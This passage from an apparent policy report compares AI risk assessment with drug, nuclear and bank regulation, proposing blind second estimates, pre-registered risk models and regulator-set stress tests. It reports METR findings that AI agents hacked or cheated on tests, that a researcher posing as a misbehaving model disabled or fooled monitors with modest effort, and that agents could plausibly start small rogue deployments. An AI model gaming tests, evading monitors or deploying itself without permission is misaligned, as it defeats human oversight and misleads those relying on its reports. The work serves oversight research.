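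At the time, NICE was proposing a faster, lighter review for drugs whose makers estimated a cost of less than £10,000 per QALY. Aripiprazole would have qualified on its maker's estimate, though Carroll and colleagues note that NICE might have spotted such cases and sent them back for full review. An AI regulator shouldn't give a developer a lighter check because the developer's own risk estimate is low, though a regulator with few staff will be tempted to. It could choose cases for full review by the AI model's capabilities, and add a few at random.

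### Patient records instead of summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also checks the data behind the calculation. A company seeking approval for a new drug generally submits individual patient records from its main trials, and the agency's statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or do a different one.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients take a new drug and 30 drop out. Of the 70 who stay, 42 improve. Another 100 take a placebo and 10 drop out. Of the 90 who stay, 45 improve. The company counts only those who stayed and reports that 60% improved on the drug and 50% on the placebo. An FDA statistician might count everyone who dropped out as not improved, and get 42% and 45%, which makes the drug look slightly worse than the placebo. Which method is right depends on why patients dropped out, so the statistician needs their records.

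For an AI model, the equivalent of the patient's record is the full transcript of a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that looked successful but in which the AI agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. A second team that received only the scores would have counted those runs as evidence of skill. Having only the scores could also hide danger, if an agent failed a test because the software crashed and the developer recorded the failure as a lack of ability.

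### METR's two assessments

Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR has made its own assessments. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. It focused on the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

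METR assembled its own case instead of starting from the companies' arguments. It tested what the agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It collected real incidents, some of which companies reported privately, to judge what the agents would try to do, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software by acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once, and current AI models do much of their hard thinking in such readable notes.

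METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected hiding or sustaining a large deployment to become substantially more plausible within months. METR gave no probabilities, so a regulator couldn't compare its conclusions numerically with a developer's estimate. But it did assess whether agents could start a small deployment separately from whether they could hide or sustain a large one, and a single grade such as "low" would combine the two.

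*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which produced a numerical estimate, and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased AI models themselves.

METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's AI models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers one input to a risk argument, not the risk itself, but it bears on Anthropic's public August report, which METR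 thought understated the acceleration under way (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR's calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Several choices moved the result:

- The main analysis gave 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and by Brinsa's account METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.
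- Adding other developers' AI models gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.
- An earlier figure in one of Anthropic's own documents was about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the rise to 1.9 to the inclusion of more unreleased models.

Regulators should look for differences like that last one, because it has one cause and anyone with the data can check it. In this case almost nobody can check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

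Outsiders can attempt a re-estimate from published figures, but they have to make more assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, under every economic model Kwa tried. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling and the conclusion.

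An outside team can also model the risk of a harm without studying any one developer, as *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did. Its median respondent's estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 was roughly three times as high if attackers could widely get AI help with powerful exploits. A regulator could combine a risk model like this with its own test of whether a new AI model can write such exploits.

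### A blind procedure for AI

METR's team read Anthropic's private risk report, with its central estimate of just under two, while working on its own assessment. A reader can't tell whether that figure anchored the team's judgment, and a regulator could remove the doubt by keeping the developer's estimate from the second team. The procedure might run as follows:

1. The regulator writes down the question: which version of the AI model, which harms, over what period and in what units. It asks both teams to state their baselines.
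2. The developer gives the regulator its estimate and a list of its assumptions in a sealed file.
3. The second team lists the scenarios it would worry about, before it sees any of the developer's reasoning.
4. The developer hands over test transcripts, safeguard records and other raw evidence, but no conclusions. The second team may ask for more and run its own tests.
5. The second team seals its own estimate and assumptions.
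6. The regulator opens both files. The teams replace one assumption at a time in a shared calculation until they can get from one estimate to the other.

If the developer has already published its estimate, the regulator may not be able to hide it completely from the second team. It could at least recruit people who haven't worked on the question before and ask them what they have read.

In one scenario from the running example, with no safeguards, the developer estimates that its AI model adds $50 million of expected harm a year, and the second team estimates $300 million. Both think attackers get past the hard step 5% of the time with the new AI model, and that an attack costs $500 million. They disagree on three other things.

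| Assumption changed, in order | Developer | Second team | Estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | $50 million |
| Attempts a year | 200 | 250 | $62.5 million |
| Success at the remaining steps | 10% | 8% | $50 million |
| Success at the hard step in the baseline | 4.5%, with existing AI models | 2%, without AI | $300 million |

The teams' differences over attempts and later steps cancel out, so the sixfold gap comes entirely from the baseline. More research wouldn't close it, because both teams may agree that criminals succeed 2% of the time unaided and 4.5% of the time with existing AI models, and still use different baselines. The regulator has to decide which of the two its rule requires.

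The two smaller differences still need attention because they cancel only by luck. If the second team were right about the attempts and the developer about the later steps, the estimates would be 62.5 million and 375 million. Both are factual questions, so the teams could look at crime reports or test how often attackers complete the later steps.

In this table, each change multiplies the estimate by the same factor whatever the order. The order matters when assumptions interact, as they do when two safeguards back each other up. The teams should then try several orders, or use the Shapley method to divide the gap in estimates among the assumptions.

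### Cost and scarce experts

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's full-time work and covered one question at one company. Thirty such assessments a year would occupy about 17 people, roughly half of METR's staff. The NRC spends $5.4 million a year on its SPAR risk models, less than $100,000 per nuclear plant, but plants change slowly and the agency built most of the models long ago.

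An AI regulator could save money by keeping one risk model for each type of scenario, such as ransomware or a stolen AI model, and updating it with new test results for each release. SPAR uses standard conventions for a similar reason. The regulator could rerun every numerical estimate it receives, since this takes little time, and change the assumptions in most of them. It could build separate risk models only for the dangers where a mistake would matter most.

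### Data and blind spots in common

A second team can't correct an error in data it takes from the developer. If a regulator had ordered a re-estimate of Anthropic's biological-weapons risk in 2025, both teams might have wrongly assumed that the filters ran on all traffic, and their close agreement would have been misleading. The developer can also withdraw data partway through. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

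SPAR has the same weakness. A reactor risk model needs "success criteria", such as how many pumps are enough to cool the core and how quickly operators must act. Dennis, Campbell and Helton explain in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the NRC took most of SPAR's criteria from the owners' PRAs. As a result, plants that should behave alike sometimes have different criteria. The NRC responded by doing its own physical calculations for some of these criteria. An AI regulator could similarly measure a few important parameters itself, as METR did when its researcher attacked Anthropic's monitors.

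According to Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains SPAR for the NRC, the agency also benchmarks SPAR against owners' PRAs and has worked with the industry's research institute to settle the technical issues that most affect both. This removes mistakes on each side, but it also makes later agreement weaker evidence because the estimates are no longer fully independent. A regulator could record each team's estimate before the teams compare their work.

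The second team's risk model will also have faults. For example, an evaluation of the NRC's practices found that the agency needed better control over changes to its SPAR models and their software. The developer should therefore be able to examine the second team's calculation as closely as that team examined the developer's.

### A second team that wants a high number

A team that a regulator hires to challenge developers, sometimes called a red team, has its own incentives to overestimate risk. An alarming result attracts attention and helps justify the next contract, while a team that agrees with the developer every year may look like a waste of money. Some people in the nuclear industry consider SPAR too pessimistic. NRC staff reply that SPAR is less detailed than the owners' PRAs, but that this doesn't necessarily make it too pessimistic.

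Members of the second team can also have conflicts of interest. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

A regulator can pay the second team the same fee whatever it finds, and require it to list where the developer was too pessimistic as well as where it was too optimistic. The regulator could also mix in test cases, such as an invented company's file with a known number of planted errors. A team that finds the planted errors but also reports ones that don't exist may be reporting false errors in its real reviews too. Over several years, the regulator could check whether the developer's or the second team's assumptions about measurable things, such as attempts per year, were more accurate.

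### When the gap stays open

Some gaps between the two teams' estimates will remain because the evidence that would resolve them doesn't exist. A gap may not matter if both estimates fall on the same side of the regulator's limit. With a limit of 400 million dollars, for example, the regulator could accept estimates of 50 million and 300 million, so long as neither team has left out a serious scenario.

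If the limit is 100 million dollars, the regulator has to decide which figure to use. Averaging the two estimates rewards exaggeration, since every 10 million dollars the developer takes off its own figure lowers the average by 5 million. The second team could likewise raise the average by inflating its figure.

The regulator would do better to find out what kind of disagreement remains between the two teams. If they disagree about the baseline or another matter of policy, the regulator should decide it once, for every developer. If they disagree about a measurable fact, the regulator can order the measurement and use the higher estimate until the result arrives. That puts the burden on the developer, which usually holds the data and can best afford the test. A developer could fairly object that this lets the second team block a release with speculation, so that team should have to say what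 evidence would lower its estimate. If it can't name any, the regulator has less reason to defer to it.

If no measurement is possible soon, the regulator can still allow part of what the developer wants. NICE did this when it approved aripiprazole for the patients in whom the evidence supported it. An AI regulator might allow a release to vetted customers, with permission that lapses on a set date unless the developer produces new evidence. It should write these rules before it opens either estimate so that it doesn't have to decide afterward, as the FAA had to when it recalculated the risk of the 737 MAX.

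## Registering the model's structure in advance

A regulator can also require the developer to write down how it will calculate the risk, and deposit that plan with a third party, before it tests a new AI model. Drug regulators have long relied on a version of this practice, called pre-registration. It limits the developer's freedom to look at the test scores first and then pick the scenarios, baseline or threshold that suit them.

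### How drug trials fix the analysis

Researchers testing a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and other measures. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each of ten unrelated measures has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is about 40%. A company that could choose its main measure after seeing the results could therefore often report that the drug worked.

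Regulators therefore expect the company to name its main measure, the primary outcome, at the start. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA has published as its own guidance, sets out the order of events for a blinded trial, in which patients and researchers don't know who is getting the drug:

1. The company writes a protocol that names the primary outcome and describes the main features of the analysis.
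2. It can put the technical details in a separate statistical analysis plan.
3. Statisticians may check the data while they are still blinded, for instance to see how many values are missing, and revise the plan. A change to a main feature requires an amendment to the protocol.
4. The company finalizes the plan and only then finds out who received the drug. It keeps a record of when it did each.

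The company can run other analyses afterward, but only those in the protocol and its amendments count as confirming that the drug works.

A vague plan can still leave room for choice. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) therefore describes an analysis that a third party could replicate exactly. It also asks the company to define in advance which effect it is estimating, including how patients who stop taking the drug will count. The company in the previous section's hypothetical trial would have had to decide how to count dropouts before it knew which method favored its drug. The company's final report must label each analysis as planned, added while the trial was blinded, or added after the results were known.

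A company can ask the FDA to agree to a trial's design beforehand. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes the procedure, which covers the design and size of certain trials and animal studies. If the FDA doesn't agree, the company can go ahead anyway, reply in writing or ask for a meeting, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. The FDA can withdraw its agreement over a "substantial scientific issue", such as a fundamental change in how doctors diagnose the disease, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*. CenterWatch reports that the FDA has withdrawn fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997.

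### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in a public database before publishing them. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have claimed success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose which measure to treat as primary.

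Registration arrived for every trial at the same time, so Kaplan and Irvin can't separate its effect from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Their list of trials suggests that fewer of the later ones measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than the number of deaths (4, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier trials). That can't explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted deaths or illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did. Kaplan and Irvin say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

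Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials give mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones reported favorable findings, but only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference for new cancer drugs. One explanation it offers is that researchers were quicker to register the trials they expected to go well.

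Psychologists have gone further with "registered reports", in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) found that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. Fixing the analysis in advance may not explain the whole gap, because the journal also gives up its power to reject a disappointing result, and researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt.

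*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) avoids the problem of comparing different trials by comparing the FDA's records of 74 trials with journal reports of them. The FDA receives a company's protocols before the trials begin, and the company must report every trial's results to win approval. Readers of the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, whereas the FDA counted 51%. Since these are the same trials, differences between drugs or patients can't explain the gap. But the gap measures selective reporting, including the 31% of trials that were never published, and the FDA had the full results as well as the plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration either.

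Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. Public registration had spread in the meantime, but companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials. Turner and colleagues accept that much of the improvement might have happened without the new rules.

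Taken together, these studies make it likely that registration reduces selective reporting, but none of them gives a regulator a figure for how much.

### Outcomes switched despite a plan

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its original protocol or registry entry. They counted a change as correct if the paper disclosed it, and found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

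The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. They published 23, and two of them rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team also departed from its own plan by adding two measures at the end, but it declared this in the paper, as the standard requires.

Turner and colleagues describe a case where changing the analysis changed the conclusion. According to the FDA, two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had failed. The trial researchers published them only in a single paper, which pooled the data and handled dropouts by a method other than the primary one. The pooled result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues instead pooled the two trials' primary results, the combined result was not statistically significant.

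A regulator that collects AI developers' plans would have to compare them with the final reports itself, since few others would have both the access and the authority to demand a correction. Checking one trial took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours. At seven hours each, 30 AI risk reports would take one person a little over five weeks. Risk models are harder to compare than lists of outcomes, but even if each check took several times as long, it would be far less work than re-estimating the risks.

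### From trials to computer models

Drug companies also submit calculations that resemble AI risk models more closely than trials do. Suppose a company has tested a drug on adults and wants to sell it for children. It might build a computer model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, adjust the model for a child's size and organs, and use it to choose the dose. As in an AI risk model, the result depends on the model's structure and parameters, and nobody has observed the outcome yet.

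ICH, the international body that issued E9, has now extended its guidance on planning to such calculations. Its regulators adopted the *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) on January 29, 2026. The European Medicines Agency has published the final text, which came into effect in the European Union on July 23, and the FDA has announced its own final version.

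M15 recommends that the company write a model analysis plan for each analysis. The plan typically includes an introduction, the objectives, the data and the methods. It should also describe how the company will check the calculation and which technical criteria the results must meet. A company that wrote a plan attaches it to the final report, and must document and justify any departures from the plan in that report. Regulators can also expect to see the data and the computer code.

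Under the guideline, a calculation needs more checking when more depends on the answer. The company rates how much the calculation will influence the decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The influence is normally rated high if the calculation is the only evidence. An AI regulator could apply the same test to risk models. A model that a developer uses mainly to choose between two safeguards needs less scrutiny than one it offers as the only reason to believe that a release is safe.

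M15 is weaker than the rules for trials in two ways. It recommends a plan but doesn't require one, and it allows the plan to be written before the company accesses the data "or" performs the analysis, whichever suits the case. A company may therefore know its data well by the time it writes the plan. This is hard to avoid, because building such models usually requires earlier data. An AI developer is in much the same position, since it learns a lot about an AI model while training it.

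### What an AI developer could register

The developer in the running example might file the following plan before it tests its new AI model. The figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule for choosing scenarios | Include every type of attack that at least two of six outside specialists think the AI model could make more harmful by $50 million a year. Two types qualify. |
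| Variables and dependencies | Attempts a year, success at the hard step, success at the remaining steps, and cost. The 10% rate for the remaining steps applies only to attackers who have passed the hard step. |
| Baseline and its date | Main calculation: no AI, with 2% success at the hard step. Second calculation: AI models on sale on March 1, with 4.5%. |
| From test scores to parameters | The AI model attempts 100 hacking tasks. Success at the hard step is 2%, plus one percentage point for every 20 tasks solved. |
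| Safeguards | They stop half of the added harm. |
| Experts | The regulator picks the six specialists. They answer separately, then discuss and answer again, and the developer reports every answer. |
| Decision threshold | If the main calculation gives more than $200 million a year, the developer strengthens the safeguards before release. |

The rule for choosing scenarios matters more than the resulting list, because a reviewer can reapply the rule to check whether any scenarios are missing. Each scenario should also specify the attacker, for example as "a criminal group with two trained programmers" rather than "a malicious user". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that when evaluators specify whom their tests are meant to represent, their assumptions are easier to scrutinize and AI systems are easier to compare.

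The link between scores and parameters needs a rule for awkward results. If the AI model solves all 100 tasks, the formula gives 7%, which may be far too low. The developer might commit in the plan to using the experts' highest estimate if the AI model solves more than 90 tasks. The plan should also set how many attempts the AI model gets at each task and what happens if the software crashes.

The plan's section on experts should cover follow-up questions. Anthropic messaged only the five employees who gave high answers in its survey. A plan that required the developer to recheck everyone's answers or nobody's would have prevented this.

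A threshold means little unless the developer also registers the calculation that will determine whether it has been crossed. METR's different analyses of Anthropic's progress fell on both sides of the company's threshold, so a developer with a similar threshold could comply with it and still determine the result by choosing the analysis.

Parts of this already exist. SaferAI published its mapping from benchmark scores to cybercrime parameters in December 2025, so anyone who applies it unchanged to an AI model released since then is using a structure that predates the model's scores. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers should eventually have to give regulators a risk assessment before a large training run. The assessment would include the capabilities and risks they expect and their testing plans, and outside assessors could comment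 on it. It would precede any scores from the new AI model, but a testing plan doesn't fix how the developer will turn those scores into an estimate of harm.

### Two amendments

Suppose the developer files its plan on March 1 and then changes it twice.

| Date | Event | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer files the plan | None yet |
| March 10 | Insurers publish records that put the cost of an attack at $400 million instead of $500 million, and the developer amends the plan | None yet |
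| March 20 | The AI model solves 60 of the 100 tasks, which gives 5% success at the hard step | $240 million |
| March 27 | The developer asks to make existing AI models the main baseline | $40 million |

The March 10 amendment is legitimate, even though it lowers the estimate by a fifth. Someone outside the company produced the evidence, the regulator can check it, and the developer made the change before the test. The estimate would have been 300 million dollars under the original plan, and the developer should report that figure too.

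The March 27 request is suspicious. The developer can make a reasonable case for using marginal risk, but that case was just as good on March 1, and the developer had already examined the existing AI models and included them in its second calculation. The only change is that it now knows its main estimate is over the limit. This is like promoting a secondary outcome in a drug trial after the primary one has failed. The regulator should publish both figures and base its decision on the 240 million.

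The decision would be harder if a rival had released a much stronger AI model on March 25. The developer could then cite the rival's model as a reason to change the baseline, but it would already know its score. The regulator could keep the March 1 baseline for the developer's current release and consider a new baseline for its next one, or it could ask a second team that hasn't seen the score whether the rival's model justifies a change.

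A workable set of rules for amendments would be fairly short:

- Each amendment carries a date, a reason and the evidence for it.
- The developer states which test results its staff had seen by then, and the final report labels the change as made before or after the scores.
- The final report gives the estimate with and without the change.
- The developer may file only one main plan for each AI model, so it can't file several and cite whichever turns out best.

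The third rule follows ordinary advice to researchers. FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, says in its guide to replication studies that departing from a plan is fine in principle if researchers list and discuss every change and explain how it affected the results.

### Problems with fixing a plan early

#### AI changes quickly

A drug trial may follow one plan for years, but developers release new AI models every few months. To avoid writing a new plan each time, a developer could register a general plan for each type of scenario and add a page or two for each release, giving the new baseline date and test version. Dated amendments can cover most other changes. If nearly every estimate needs large amendments after the scores are known, the regulator should stop treating the plans as a real constraint.

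#### New threats appear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testing before release can't anticipate every way an AI model may fail. Suppose the testers in the running example find that the AI model can talk employees into giving up their passwords, which lets attackers skip the hard step. The developer should include this scenario even though nobody had listed it on March 1. If it adds 60 million dollars after safeguards, the developer should report both 240 million under the amended plan and 300 million with the addition, and the regulator should act on the higher figure.

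Removing a scenario after the scores arrive is more suspect than adding one, so the regulator could make removals wait until the next plan. A developer could fairly object that late changes could then raise the estimate but never lower it. Reporting the estimate with and without late additions partly addresses this objection by showing how much those additions contributed to the total. The regulator could also accept late evidence of a benefit, such as the AI model's help in repairing software flaws, if an outside team has verified it.

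#### The developer can explore before it registers

A developer could run the tests in private, see the scores and then file a plan that suits those scores. The regulator can make this harder by having an outside group keep the test tasks secret until the developer has filed. It can also demand a log of earlier test runs and penalize false entries. But developers test their models throughout training, so they will usually have a fair idea of how the models will do. Drug researchers can keep everyone involved in a trial from knowing who received the drug, but there is no equivalent way to keep developers from knowing their own models' abilities.

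Registration stops a developer from changing the model's structure after the test, but it doesn't stop it from choosing a favorable structure at the outset. A drug company can't be sure before a trial which outcome will look best, but an AI developer can often tell before seeing any scores which choices will lower its estimate. In the running example, using existing AI models as the baseline or dropping a harmful scenario lowers the estimate whatever the score.

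No registration rule can fix this, so the regulator has to examine the plan as well as store it. It could agree to the design before testing begins, as the FDA does in its special protocol assessments. It could also require the plan to include the calculation with the main choices reversed. In the running example, the developer would have to publish estimates for both baselines, whatever the test showed.

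#### A bad structure can become permanent

Once a regulator has approved a plan, both sides have a reason to defend it. The developer has built its testing around the plan, and the regulator would have to admit that it missed something if the plan changed. Suppose a reviewer later finds that the risk model treats two safeguards as independent when the same trick defeats both. The developer should correct the mistake, even if the scores are already in, and report the estimates from before and after the correction. If a correction would lower the estimate, a second team should first confirm that the correction is right.

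The regulator should also keep the power to withdraw its agreement, as the FDA does. It should give every plan an expiry date, so that someone has to look at the structure again. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, had no such deadline for revising its stress test as the housing market changed. When a new structure replaces an old one, the developer could run both for one release, so that people can tell how much of any change in the estimate came from the AI model and how much from the new calculation.

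## Stress tests in which the regulator sets the scenario

Registering a plan stops a developer from changing its scenarios after a test, but the developer still picks them. In bank stress tests, the regulator picks the scenario. It describes a severe recession, then works out how much each large bank would lose and whether the bank would still have enough capital. Nobody has to estimate how likely the recession is.

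### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

The United States ran its first stress test in 2009, when investors could not tell which banks were sound. Regulators described a recession worse than forecasters expected and estimated what 19 large institutions would lose in it. Ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine raised their share privately within six months (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), worked on the test at the Treasury and attributes much of its success to the government funds that backed the banks.

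The Fed now runs the test every year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The Fed publishes a scenario, which sets the path of unemployment, house prices and other economic variables. Unemployment normally peaks at 10% or more, so the imagined downturn is steepest in good times, when borrowers look safest.
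2. Banks hand over detailed data on their loans and other assets.
3. The Fed projects each bank's income and losses over nine quarters, using 21 component models. It assumes that the bank keeps its balance sheet the same size, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending.
4. The Fed finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio reaches and sets a "stress capital buffer" to cover the fall.

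Suppose a bank's capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 8% at the worst point of the scenario. The bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of those assets over the next year. Its buffer is the 4-point fall plus the dividends, or 4.5%. It must hold this on top of the ordinary minimum, which is also 4.5%, so it needs 9% in all. If the projected losses had been one percentage point lower, it would have needed 8%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that difference is $10 billion of capital.

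### When banks run their own loss models

The Fed applies the same parameters to every bank, so two banks with identical loans get identical projected loan losses. The drawback is that its models leave out some differences between banks.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives EU banks a common scenario and common rules, but each bank projects its losses with its own models. Supervisors then challenge results that look too favorable. A bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, but it benefits from projecting low losses. German banks with a similar incentive understated risk in their ordinary capital models.

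In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) tested whether European banks had adjusted their models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. They worked out how each bank's 2014 projections had responded to the 2014 scenario, then used that relationship to predict what the same models would have projected under the 2016 scenario, allowing for changes in how risky the bank's loans were. They attributed the remaining gap between predicted and reported losses to changes in the bank's models.

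In a hypothetical example, a bank's 2014 figures imply that it loses an extra 0.5% of its loans for every percentage point that unemployment rises. Unemployment rises four points in the 2014 scenario, so the bank's projected loss is 2%. It rises six points in the 2016 scenario, so the old model would project a loss of 3%. If the bank reports 2.2% and its loans are no safer than before, the new model has lowered the projected loss by 0.8 percentage points.

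Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most. The effect was stronger at banks that relied more on internal ratings, their own estimates of borrowers' risk. Niepmann and Stebunovs call this manipulation in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a summary for economists.

Some of the pattern could be a statistical accident. If the researchers overestimated how strongly a bank's 2014 model reacted to unemployment, they would predict too large a rise in losses, and the bank's honest figure would look like a favorable change. That would produce the same link between a harsh scenario and a large apparent reduction. But this error would not obviously make the link stronger at banks that use internal ratings, so the pattern probably isn't entirely accidental.

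Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara had earlier studied the 2011 and 2014 tests and concluded that the results were informative and not biased. Niepmann and Stebunovs, who adapted their method, acknowledge this finding. The two conclusions are compatible, because banks may have learned between 2014 and 2016 how to soften the test. But the earlier finding is a reason not to assume that banks always game the tests.

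Researchers at SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, applied the method to the 2018 test before the results came out. They assumed that banks had not changed their models since 2016, and still expected lower losses than in 2016 because of the scenario. They also questioned whether a shock starting in the United States was the greatest danger to European banks. So a prescribed scenario can make banks look safer than they are, even when the banks have done nothing to bring that about. Outsiders also have trouble checking the supervisors' calculations, since the EBA does not publish the benchmark parameters it uses to turn a scenario into loan losses.

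### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test can give the wrong result even when the regulator, rather than the firm, builds the model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, wrote its own stress test for them, published it in full and based their capital requirements on the results. Both companies were passing the test not long before September 2008, when the government took control of them to prevent their collapse.

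In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that the regulator never changed the model's structure or parameters while the rule was in force, though the mortgage market changed in that time. Suppose the regulator had used records from years when lenders checked borrowers' incomes to estimate that 2% of a certain kind of loan would default in a downturn. If lenders then stopped checking, the true figure might rise to 6%, but the test would still require capital for 2%.

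The other fault was the scenario, whose fall in house prices Frame and colleagues judged "insufficiently dire". Correcting the test would therefore have required both updated parameters and a harsher scenario.

An earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), presents the case as a lesson about a fully disclosed test. Disclosure doesn't seem to have been the direct cause of the failure, because a secret test with outdated parameters and a mild scenario would also have failed. Disclosure may have made the faults harder to fix, if a regulator has to reopen a public rule to change the equations in it. It also didn't get the faults fixed, since the regulator left the model unchanged during the years when anyone could read it.

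### A secret test or a public one

A bank can't find the mistakes in a model that the regulator keeps secret, and may have to hold billions of dollars of extra capital because of one. But if the regulator publishes the model, the bank can look for assets whose risk it understates and buy more of them.

Firms can exploit even a partly secret test when the scenario is predictable. In the late 2010s, Barr recalls, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they would have given little real protection, because they soon expired and would have become far too expensive to renew as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

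#### The Fed's decision to publish

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would open its models to public comment, and bank trade groups sued it the same month to get more transparency and a say in the rules. The detailed proposal followed in October 2025. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Fed staff memo (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), lists what the Fed would disclose: each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives the staff had considered.

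*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao (2026) in the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever set causes them larger losses.

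In the meantime, the Fed has frozen banks' buffers until 2027, when it may recalculate them with models that reflect the public's comments. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the largest banks lost less capital in the test than in any year since the Fed reformed it in 2020, but that the result changed no bank's requirement. A smaller loss can mean safer banks or an easier test. Barr had said the proposed 2026 scenario was at the mild end compared with earlier years.

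#### The arguments

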